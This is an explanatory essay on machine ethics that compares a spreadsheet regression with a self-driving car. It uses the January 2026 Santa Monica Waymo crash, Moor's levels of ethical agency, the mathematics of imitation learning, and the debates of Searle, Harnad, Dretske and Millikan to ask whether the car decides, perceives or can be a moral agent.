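# Is a Self-Driving Car's Decision Morally Different from a Spreadsheet Regression? What Makes a System a Moral Agent

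## What it means to ask whether a machine is a moral agent

A spreadsheet and a self-driving car both turn numbers into other numbers, yet people commonly say that the spreadsheet calculates and the car decides. The question of whether these words reflect a moral difference belongs to machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science. The field studies how machines ought to behave and whether any machine could be a moral agent, roughly a being that can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it.

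A road engineer has a spreadsheet that lists the speeds of some test cars and the distances they took to stop. She runs a regression, which fits a function to the data to predict stopping distance from speed with as little error as possible. When she types in 17 miles per hour, a cell shows the predicted stopping distance, which has no further effect unless someone reads it.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator aboard hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and she had minor injuries. In the company's account, which Education Week (2026) quotes, the "Waymo Driver" (Waymo's name for its driving system) detected her as she emerged and braked hard, slowing the car from roughly 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

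Five days later, the US road-safety regulator opened a file on the crash. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators want to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Nobody would ask that about the engineer's spreadsheet cell. But the Office of Defects Investigation opened the file, and its form lists the driving system as a product, with a manufacturer and an estimated 3,067 units, much as it might list a faulty seat belt. In the same two pages, the regulator treats the car as a product that may be defective and as a driver that may have been careless.

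### Four things "morally different" can mean

Someone who calls the car morally different from the spreadsheet may mean that the car's output has more serious effects, that the car makes choices, that it can deserve praise or blame, or that it has interests of its own that people ought to consider. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The gravity of a system's effects does not settle whether it is a moral agent. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor imagines a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year. It does useful work until the end of 1999, then has bad effects because it treats dates in the new century as earlier than dates in the old one, although its code has not changed. A regression can also do more damage than most cars ever will. If a hospital sets drug doses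 from a spreadsheet with a wrong coefficient, many patients could die, but nobody would suppose that the spreadsheet had chosen anything.

Making a choice is not enough to deserve blame. Suppose a toddler alone in a parked car releases the handbrake because she likes the click, and the car rolls into a wall. She chose that lever over the others within reach and meant to pull it, but no sensible person blames her for the damage. A person can also deserve blame without causing any damage. A driver who reads messages while passing a school has done wrong even if every child is indoors. A newborn baby makes hardly any choices and deserves neither praise nor blame, but its interests count as much as anyone's.

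### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

In philosophy, an agent is a system that acts, rather than one that merely has things happen to it or inside it. A driver acts when she brakes, but a coffee cup doesn't act when it slides off her dashboard. Philosophers disagree about what acting requires. A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. To be morally responsible for an act is to be an appropriate target of praise or blame for it. This takes more than causing harm, which a patch of ice can do. It also differs from legal liability, which may fall on an employer who did nothing wrong.

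A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, whether or not it is a moral agent. "Patient" here has its old sense of one who undergoes something. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that moral agents have responsibilities and that moral patients have rights because harm to them matters.

Toddlers and dogs show why we should distinguish agents, moral patients and moral agents. Both act, so they are agents, and both can suffer, so they are moral patients, but on the usual view neither is a moral agent. Müller mentions simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices. An owner who scolds a dog for stealing a sausage is training it more than holding it to account. A minority of philosophers disagree about animals, and think that some act out of something like empathy and have a lesser kind of moral agency. Toddlers become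 moral agents gradually, so there is no exact age at which blame becomes fair.

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion and little empathy or remorse, are a harder case. They plan and act, and they can be hurt. Many can recite the moral rules as well as anyone, though the rules seem to matter little to them. Some philosophers hold that a person who knows a rule and is able to keep it is to blame for breaking it. Others reply that it is unfair to blame someone who cannot see why the rule matters. The case is relevant to machines because engineers can write a rule into a car without giving the car anything that resembles caring about it.

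Companies raise the opposite puzzle, because they may be moral agents without being moral patients. A carmaker signs contracts and recalls vehicles, the law gives it rights and duties, and the public blames it when it hides a fault. People have long disputed whether the company itself deserves the blame or only the people in it do. But hardly anyone thinks a company can feel pain. If companies are moral agents, they are a counterexample to what Müller reports as the normal understanding, that every moral agent is also a moral patient.

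Authors also use "moral agent" in weaker senses than the one above. Müller notes that several of them borrow "agent" from software engineering, where questions of rights and responsibility do not arise. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) argues that a robot need not be a person to be a real moral agent. Sullins requires, among other things, that the robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that one can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. So two writers can give opposite answers about the same robot just because they define "moral agent" differently.

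### Moor's scale, and where the machines fall on it

The usual way to sort machines is a four-level scale that Moor published in 2006 in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* and later restated.

Moor's lowest level is ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. His examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. The next level is implicit ethical agents, whose designers have built ethical considerations into them, typically for safety or security. For example, a cash machine pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. Moor calls these designed reflexes.

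An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor says it acts from ethics, "not merely according to ethics". A full ethical agent can do the same, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the property of being about something, as a driver's belief is about the road. Normal adult humans are Moor's prime example of full ethical agents.

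Moor's lower levels concern what a machine does and how it comes to do it, but the top level differs in kind because it adds facts about what sort of being the machine is. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that his levels do not help draw technical distinctions. Others have quietly changed the top level. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), for example, defines a full moral agent as one that can decide its own criteria of right and wrong, without mentioning consciousness.

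The engineer's spreadsheet belongs at the bottom of the scale, beside the watch and the date program. It could move up a level if she added a rule that blanks out any prediction for speeds beyond those tested, much as a bank caps withdrawals. People dispute whether it should be called an agent. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, say that a plain kettle has an ethical impact because it can burn a hand, but that it does not act in any meaningful sense. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If that is right, only the top level of the scale contains agents, and the levels below it contain only useful and dangerous objects.

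An airbag is an implicit ethical agent. It inflates when a sensor registers a violent deceleration, because engineers designed it to save the people in the car. Formosa and Ryan put a kettle with a circuit-breaker at the same level for a similar reason. Apart from the dispute over the word "agent", this is the least problematic of the four classifications.

The driverless car is hard to place on Moor's scale. Much of what happened in Santa Monica looks implicit, since engineers built the car to brake for people. Müller gives a safe autopilot as an example of Moor's implicit level. Formosa and Ryan, however, describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane when a crash is unavoidable and swerves towards the smaller number, following the utilitarian principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. They call this car an explicit ethical agent, though a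 crude one confined to a single domain, and they think a very simple version could probably be built already.

For Formosa and Ryan, a car is an explicit ethical agent if its program represents happiness as the thing to maximise. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) would probably disagree. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, they argue that a machine is only implicitly ethical if it is given a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and computes the action with the highest utility. The same is true if the machine infers the numbers itself, so long as it does so without autonomy. A calculator, after all, can be said to maximise the utility of correct arithmetic. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think the inner workings of such systems are too opaque to settle whether a machine is explicitly ethical, and prefer a test that an outside observer can apply.

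Their test has two conditions. First, some theory of which actions are ethical must partly predict what the machine does, and do so better than any other known theory. Second, nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those ethical actions. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner that pushes a toddler down the stairs. If the cleaner is implicitly ethical, it did not choose to do so in any relevant sense, and any blame goes to its developers or the parents. If it is explicitly ethical, it has done something wrong unless it has a good excuse.

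A driverless car easily meets the second condition, since no one can promise that a car in open traffic will never hit a child. Whether it meets the first depends on evidence that a theory of considerate driving predicts its behaviour better than one that mentions only speeds and distances. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think that some expectations call for explicit agency, such as the expectation that a car will break a traffic rule when this greatly reduces the risk of a serious accident. But the second condition awkwardly excludes any car that its manufacturer has made fully predictable, as well as a woman so decent that her friends could guarantee her conduct towards toddlers. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already allowed that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree, which may be the most accurate description of present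 cars.

Few people object to placing the adult at the top level, but it is still an open question which of her features put her there. Moor himself doubts that a machine would need consciousness to do ethics competently. The adult also doesn't always operate at the top level. In an emergency she may brake before she has thought anything, and for that half-second she works much like the airbag.

A machine's place in Moor's ranking matters for what people do after an accident. Moor suggests that we could hold a robot below the top level "causally responsible" and repair it so that it acts better in future, but nobody proposes to deal with a careless driver only in that way.

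### The parts of a decision

Braking for a child involves several things that could occur separately, so a single label for the whole car hides which of them apply to it. A human driver in the same street perceives the child, weighs a hard stop against the risk from the van close behind her, selects braking over swerving, and acts by pressing the pedal. When a police officer asks why she stopped, she gives the reason that a child ran out. She is also responding to a moral reason, since she would have cared much less about a plastic bag because a bag cannot be hurt. Afterwards she has to answer for the outcome to the child's parents and perhaps to a court, including for how fast she was driving past a school at that hour.

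A machine might have the earlier parts of moral agency and lack the later ones, or have something that only looks like one of them from outside, so we need to compare the spreadsheet, the car and the driver on each part separately. The engineer types the numbers into her spreadsheet, which controls no physical equipment. The car has cameras and brakes and slowed before any person told it to, but it did not call for help. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911 after the collision and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

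## What a spreadsheet regression computes and what a self-driving car computes

The road engineer opens a new sheet to predict how far a person turns the steering wheel when the car strays from the middle of its lane. She has three recordings of a skilled driver. When the car was 1 decimetre (10 centimetres) to the right of centre, he turned the wheel 2 degrees to the left. At 2 decimetres he turned it 3 degrees, and at 3 decimetres he turned it 5.

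### Fitting the line

No straight line passes through all three points, so she needs a rule for choosing a line. The usual rule is least squares, which squares each line's error at every point, adds up the squares, and picks the line with the smallest total. Squaring stops errors above and below the line from cancelling out, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

With three points she can do this by hand. The average offset is 2 and the average correction is 3.33. The offsets differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the corrections differ from theirs by −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Multiplying each pair and adding gives 1.33 + 0 + 1.67 = 3. The squared differences of the offsets add up to 2. The slope is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. A least-squares line always passes through the average point, so the intercept is 3.33 − 1.5 × 2 = 0.33:

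correction = 1.5 × offset + 0.33

This line gives 1.83, 3.33 and 4.83 degrees where the driver gave 2, 3 and 5, and its squared errors total about 0.17. A line through the first and last points misses the middle point by half a degree, for a larger squared error of 0.25.

For an offset of 4 decimetres, the sheet shows 6.3 degrees. Nobody recorded the driver at 4 decimetres, so this is a guess that the pattern continues. The formula would also return 600 degrees for an offset of 400 decimetres, even though a car with that offset would be off the road.

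### Wiring the cell to the steering wheel

Now suppose she connects a camera and a motor to the spreadsheet. The camera measures the offset and writes it into the input cell 30 times a second, and the motor turns the wheel to the angle in the output cell. The formula is the same, but the spreadsheet is now a crude lane-keeping system.

The intercept of 0.33 was harmless on the page, but in the car it turns the wheel slightly to the left even when the car is centred. The wheel is straight only when the car is 0.22 decimetres (about two centimetres) left of centre, and the car weaves from side to side around that line. It weaves because the offset does not measure which way the car is pointing. When the car reaches the line, it is still angled across the lane, so it overshoots. Any lag in the camera or the motor makes each swing wider than the last.

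She could fix the weaving by adding a column for the car's heading. But she could not have found the fault by checking the fit, since no straight line fits those three points better. The car weaves because each steering angle changes the next offset the camera measures. Engineers call a system a closed loop when its outputs change its next inputs. Her stopping-distance sheet was not a closed loop, because its answers did not affect the next speed she typed.

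### Imitation learning is regression with more parameters

Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA built something very like the wired spreadsheet, with a neural network in place of the line. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe collecting about 72 hours of human driving and pairing video frames with the driver's steering command at that moment. They then trained the network to give the same commands. This is imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of skilled drivers. A policy is the function that maps what a system has observed to what it does next.

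The same objective covers the engineer's line and NVIDIA's network:

choose θ to minimise Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

In her sheet, xᵢ is an offset, yᵢ is the driver's correction, f is a straight line, and θ is two numbers, the slope and the intercept. In NVIDIA's car, xᵢ is a camera image, yᵢ is the driver's steering command, f is a network of nine layers, and θ is about 250,000 numbers. NVIDIA minimised the average of the squared errors instead of their sum, which doesn't change the best θ.

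She would also recognise most of the arithmetic inside the network. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the result. Without the non-linear function, the layers together would amount to one linear formula. A simple calculation gives the best slope and intercept, but none gives the best 250,000 weights, so a program repeatedly compares the network's command with the human's and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference.

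Many newer policies output a probability for each possible action, and training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to what the human did. This is closely related to least squares. If the probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around the network's prediction, the logarithm equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so maximising the logarithm minimises the squared error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, as "a standard supervised learning problem". So a car trained this way literally runs on a regression.

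The extra parameters let the network learn features that nobody specified. For the regression, the engineer decided in advance that offset was the quantity that mattered. NVIDIA's network had only the human steering angle as a training signal, but Bojarski and colleagues found that activity in its early layers traced the outline of an unpaved road. When they showed it a picture of a forest with no road, the same layers produced mostly noise.

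### Why small errors grow

Standard regression theory assumes that new cases resemble those in the data and that the answer to one case does not affect the next. Neither assumption holds for a self-driving car. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how much error can result when these assumptions fail.

Suppose that a policy imitates a human driver and picks a wrong action with probability e at each step in situations the human encountered. If the car stayed in such situations, it would make about eT mistakes over T steps. But a single mistake may take the car into a situation for which the data contain no example, and the policy may then go on making mistakes until the end of the drive. A first mistake at step t can therefore lead to errors at all the remaining T − t steps. Summing over the whole drive gives about eT²/2 bad steps, which is on the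 order of eT².

For example, a drive of 1,000 steps lasts about half a minute at 30 frames a second. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the simple estimate is 0.1 mistakes. The estimate that allows for compounding is about 50 bad steps, and it roughly quadruples if the drive is twice as long.

Under the theorem, if no step can cost more than 1, the imitator's expected total cost over T steps is at most the human's plus eT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems do lead to costs that high. It is still a worst case. On an ordinary road, a driver who is slightly out of position can usually steer back, and so can a policy trained on enough examples of steering back.

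Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA warn that a car trained only on human driving will slowly drift off the road, since good drivers rarely show how to recover from bad positions. They therefore added images shifted and rotated to look as though the car were out of place, and labelled each with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, their car then steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that even 30 million examples were not enough for plain behaviour cloning. They distorted the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road, and added penalties for both.

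Ross and colleagues had proposed a more direct remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert records what she would have done in each situation it reaches, and her answers go into the training data for the next round. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Theorists still disagree about how serious the problem is in general. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and training uses the logarithmic objective above, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to T rather than quadratically, and need not grow at all when the total reward at stake stays fixed. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such guarantees need a very exact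 match with the expert, which is feasible when the actions are words or chess moves but not when they are continuous quantities such as steering angles.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much worse result for continuous actions. In some systems, any smooth imitator without randomness makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in those systems die away by themselves. The engineer's line is such an imitator. The researchers also find that policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can data that cover a wide enough spread of situations. In practice, engineers have to let a steering policy drive, usually in simulation first, before they trust it.

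### What reinforcement learning adds

Another weakness of the squared-error objective is that it penalises a two-degree steering error equally on an empty road and beside a cyclist, because it measures only the distance from what the human did. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy by rewarding and penalising the results of its own actions.

Researchers at Waymo combined the two methods. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco with this objective:

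maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected total reward R when the policy π takes action a in situation s at each step t of a simulated drive. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The second term is the earlier imitation score, weighted by λ. One part of the reward is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from the nearest other vehicle, and becomes negative as the gap closes. Another part penalises coming too near the edge of the road. People chose these penalties, much as they choose the weights in a cost function, a formula that scores planned paths by their drawbacks.

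On the most difficult scenarios, the combined policy had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the combined policy, and produced swerves and abrupt acceleration. One limitation is that the other road users in the simulator only replayed recorded movements, so they never reacted to the car.

This method also includes a regression. Alongside the policy, Lu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how much reward would follow a given action. Training minimised the squared difference between that estimate and a target, which was the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of later reward. The data came from the policy's own simulated driving as well as from recorded human driving, so the policy can learn to avoid a crash that no driver in the recordings came close to having.

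### Inside a Waymo car

Waymo has described its current system in two blog posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Both posts are about a product the company sells, and neither contains formulas.

When a Waymo car approaches a parked SUV with a child behind it, as in Santa Monica, its cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, send readings to a computer in the car that also holds a detailed map. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), every step from these readings to the driving command happens on board, and the system processes decisions "within milliseconds".

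A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines the readings over time. It outputs a list of labeled objects, along with embeddings, long rows of numbers whose format comes from training rather than an engineer's list. This is the fast part of the system. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov used almost this example, an object that appears from behind a parked car, to explain why speed and accuracy matter so much.

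A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, also processes the camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini model so that it could draw on general knowledge about unusual scenes. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lane past it may be clear, but the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, so this one supplies what the company calls "hints". It would probably be of little use in the half-second after a child runs into the road.

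Both networks feed a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates candidate trajectories for the car. A trajectory is a planned path over the next few seconds, given as positions and times. According to Understanding AI's article, Waymo trains the decoder on real driving by correcting it when it fails to predict what the driver did, and the corrections pass back into the other two networks. This is also imitation learning, but on a much larger scale.

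A separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer, which Waymo calls "a hard backstop", rejects any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it seems to be more than a short list of fixed rules. The company doesn't explain what the car does after a rejection. Once a trajectory passes, the car brakes or steers, the next readings reflect its new position and speed, and the cycle repeats.

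Most of the training takes place elsewhere. Waymo first trains very large "teacher" networks, then trains smaller "student" networks, which fit in the car, to reproduce what the teachers do. It trains the students in a simulator that rewards and penalises their actions. Unlike the simulation Lu and colleagues used, this one is closed-loop, and the surrounding traffic reacts when the car brakes. Waymo built one version of the simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can use it to rerun a recorded drive and test, for instance, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

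Another set of networks, the Critic, looks for poor driving both in the simulator and on the road. Engineers use what it finds to produce better examples, retrain the driving system, and test the result before they release it to the fleet. Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving system would be "grading its own homework". But according to the company, the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so all three could miss the same problem.

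Waymo's system can be described as a fast network and a slow network that pass numbers to a third. Waymo's own vocabulary goes well beyond this description. It labels the encoder "Think Fast" and the vision-language model "Think Slow", after psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic thought and slow, effortful thought. It credits the slower model with "deep, deliberative reasoning", and writes that driving without a human exposes the system to "the true gravity of its decisions".

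Such words may be only technical jargon. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) notes that language researchers have used "predict" for sorting texts since at least the 1990s, and that many of them don't mean a mental process by it, although the public may hear a claim about understanding. The words also help to sell cars. Raquel Urtasun, who heads the rival company Waabi, complains in Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026) that black-box driving models output an action "without explicit reasoning or thinking". When companies compete over whose system reasons, their wording is poor evidence that anything in the car deliberates.

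### "It is only regression, so it decides nothing"

The engineer could now object to saying that the car decides. Every stage of the car's computation turns numbers into other numbers, using weights that people set by reducing an error or increasing a score. Her spreadsheet does this too, and it decides nothing. It is hard to see why adding parameters to a formula would make it start to decide.

Critics of chatbots reason similarly. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that a language model has no opinions or beliefs because "it just models a distribution of token sequences" (tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes). On this view, treating a model of the mind as a mind is a category mistake.

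The objection is partly correct. If computing a weighted sum were enough for deciding, the spreadsheet would decide too, so whatever makes the car different must be something else. The objection also refutes the idea that a system must be deciding because it is large or because its makers cannot follow every step.

But it does not follow that the car decides nothing. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have some mental capacity because it can be described in low-level terms, such as statistical calculations or linear algebra. They compare this to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. When a human driver brakes for a child, we can also describe what happens as neurons firing and muscles contracting,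 without using the words "see" or "decide", but we wouldn't conclude that she decided nothing.

Millière and Buckner say that the argument is valid only with evidence that a system of the kind described cannot have the capacity. The engineer has offered no such evidence about regression. She has described how people set the car's weights, which leaves open what the finished system does with them. A driving instructor also shapes her pupil by correcting his errors, and the pupil may still make decisions at the wheel. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly argues that although engineers train language models to predict the next token, calling one "just a next-token predictor" leaves too much out.

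*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current language models are mechanistically next-token predictors, but points out that a predictor connected to tools can implement a policy over actions, and that what it observes then feeds into its later predictions. The paper recommends that claims about risk and capability specify the whole deployed system. By that standard, "regression" describes one part of Waymo's car but explains little about how the parts work together.

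The engineer could change her claim from "only regression" to "only computation", which would cover the validation layer and everything else in the car. She would then need a reason to think that no computation could amount to deciding, however people organised it. Some philosophers believe this, mostly because of their views about meaning or consciousness, but a least-squares fit isn't evidence either way.

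The comparison with brains removes one reason for denying that the car decides, but it gives no reason to believe that it does. A kettle also has a low-level description, and nobody concludes from this that it makes decisions. We have other evidence that people decide, because we know what it is like to make up our own minds, and we can ask others what they considered and see whether their conduct fits. The low-level description of the brain doesn't overturn that evidence. Whether there is comparable evidence for the car is in dispute.

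Good driving does not show that a car decides the way a person does, because many different internal processes can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses Centaur, a model based on a language model that predicts how people behave in many psychological experiments. It warns against the "ascription fallacy", which is inferring that a machine and a person use the same process because their performance matches.

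Millière and Buckner recount that in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a sensible answer to any question a judge might ask. It would talk like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, since it would only look up answers. A car built the same way would store a trajectory for every possible history of sensor readings. No computer could hold such a table, but if one could, and someone had filled it in from the outputs of Waymo's system, the car would brake for the child at the same moment and just as hard as Waymo's would.

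If Block's machine is not intelligent, it is hard to say that the table decides to brake. So any argument that Waymo's car decides must depend partly on how it comes to brake. The wired spreadsheet has a sensor, a motor and a closed loop, but few people would say that it decides to turn the wheel. It computes one angle from each offset, without comparing alternatives. According to Waymo, one network in its car predicts what the people nearby will do and proposes paths for the car, and a separate layer can reject a path before the car follows it.

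## Perceiving: whether the car's internal states are about the road

When a cyclist rides ahead of a self-driving car, the car's computer records an object with a position, a speed and usually a label such as "bicycle". Engineers call this record a track. Anyone who says that the car perceives the cyclist implies that the track is about him, much as a driver's belief that there is a cyclist ahead is about him. This aboutness is the intentionality that Moor requires of a full ethical agent, and it has no special connection with intending to do something. Searle (1980) says in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that beliefs and desires have intentionality, but gloom about nothing in particular does not.

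The engineer's spreadsheet has only borrowed intentionality. Her fitted line gives a steering correction of 3.33 degrees for an offset of 2 decimetres. Suppose a colleague copies the sheet and relabels the first column as a house's floor area in hundreds of square metres and the second as its price in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cell that meant 3.33 degrees now means a price of $333,000, although every number and formula is the same.

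The spreadsheet cell's intentionality is derived, because its number is about a house only if someone interprets it that way. Intrinsic intentionality needs no interpreter. A driver's belief that a child is in the road seems to be intrinsically about the child, even if nobody else knows the driver has it. If the car's track is about a cyclist only because an engineer labeled it "bicycle", then its intentionality is derived like the cell's, and the car does not perceive the cyclist.

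### Searle's room and the robot reply

Searle argues that a computer program can never have more than derived intentionality. He imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thinks any meaning the symbols have is in the minds of the people who write and use the program.

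One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another reply, closer to the case of a self-driving car, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and only matches shapes. He thinks the robot has no intentional states and moves as it does because of "its electrical wiring and its program".

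This answer is weaker than the one about the memorised rulebook. The man's ignorance matters only if he is the part of the system that should understand, and a driver can understand what a child is even though no single cell in her visual cortex does. The man also can't memorise a camera or a set of brakes, so the system now includes more than him. Searle says only that his earlier reasons apply to this larger system too.

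Searle accepts that some machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He claims that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that whether other materials could have them is an empirical question. But he does not say precisely which powers these are, so we cannot inspect a car to find out whether it has them.

### The dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could have meanings that are not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. A spreadsheet is similar, because its formulas refer to other cells, which contain only numbers or more formulas.

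Harnad thinks a system needs more than a camera to solve the problem, because the hard part is picking out the things that its symbols refer to. He proposes two kinds of representation to do this. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, and they let a creature tell two horses apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from donkeys and everything else, which lets the creature identify a horse. A name such as "horse" gets its meaning by being attached to a categorical representation. Harnad suggests neural networks as a natural way to learn the features.

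The wired spreadsheet has a camera, but the camera's own software finds the lane and sends the spreadsheet a single number. A modern car is much closer to Harnad's proposal. NVIDIA's network learned to detect the edges of roads without being given labelled roads, and Waymo's encoder turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad directed his grounding problem only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks too. So a car that uses neural networks might escape Harnad's problem without answering Searle's argument. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) adds that Harnad's kind of grounding concerns physical reference and was not meant to solve the general problem of aboutness. It holds that none of the proposed solutions really solves that general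 problem.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

The simple theory that a track is about whatever causes it is hard to believe, because it implies that a track can never be incorrect. Pedestrians usually cause the "pedestrian" track, but a life-size cardboard figure outside a shop could cause it too. On this theory, the track would then be about pedestrians or cardboard figures, so it would be correct both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the distinction between correct and incorrect representation "arguably central".

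Being incorrect is different from being broken. A worn brake pad fails to do its job, but it isn't mistaken about anything. A track that shows a clear lane when a woman is about to step into it is false, even if every part of the car works as its makers intended. This is why the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan think any theory of content, meaning what a state is about, must explain misrepresentation. Both try to explain it by appealing to functions, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

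Feser (2010) explains Dretske's idea with a faulty doorbell. When it rings with nobody there, we still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. People gave the bell this function, so its meaning is derived. But Dretske thinks some functions are natural and come from an organism's needs. For example, some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them.

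On Dretske's account, as Stich summarises it, learning can also give an internal state a function. Suppose a state happens to indicate some condition in the world, and conditioning then makes it cause a movement because it indicates that condition. Indicating the condition is now the state's function, so the state represents the condition. Since it also helps to shape behaviour, it is a belief or at least a "proto-belief".

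Millikan puts more weight on history and on use. In Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* (1993), a thing's function depends on its evolutionary history, not on what it is now disposed to do, so a thing can have a function it is unable to perform. A representation's content depends on its "consumer", the part of the system or the other animal that uses it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call means a leopard and the second an eagle, because each response helps the monkeys survive that predator.

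The choice between these accounts can change what a state is about. According to *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan, Dretske's approach seems to imply that the bacteria's magnets indicate north, since magnetic north moves them. But the bacteria have no use for north, and if we go by what the magnets do for them, the content is closer to "this way is away from the oxygen".

The engineer gave her stopping-distance cell its function, so on either account its content is derived, like the doorbell's. The car is more complicated because nobody chose the relevant internal activity in advance. Training adjusts a network until the activity that correlates with cyclists starts to control the steering and brakes, and the activity gains that control because of the correlation. This is very close to Dretske's description of learning, and the part of the car that plans its path is a consumer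 in Millikan's sense.

A trainer's purposes do not by themselves make content derived, so people's choice of recordings and rewards does not settle whether the car's function is theirs. The trainer of a guide dog also chooses the rewards, and few people would conclude that the dog's perception of a kerb belongs to the trainer. The comparison with the car is limited, though, because a dog has needs and working senses before anyone trains it, and a driving network has neither.

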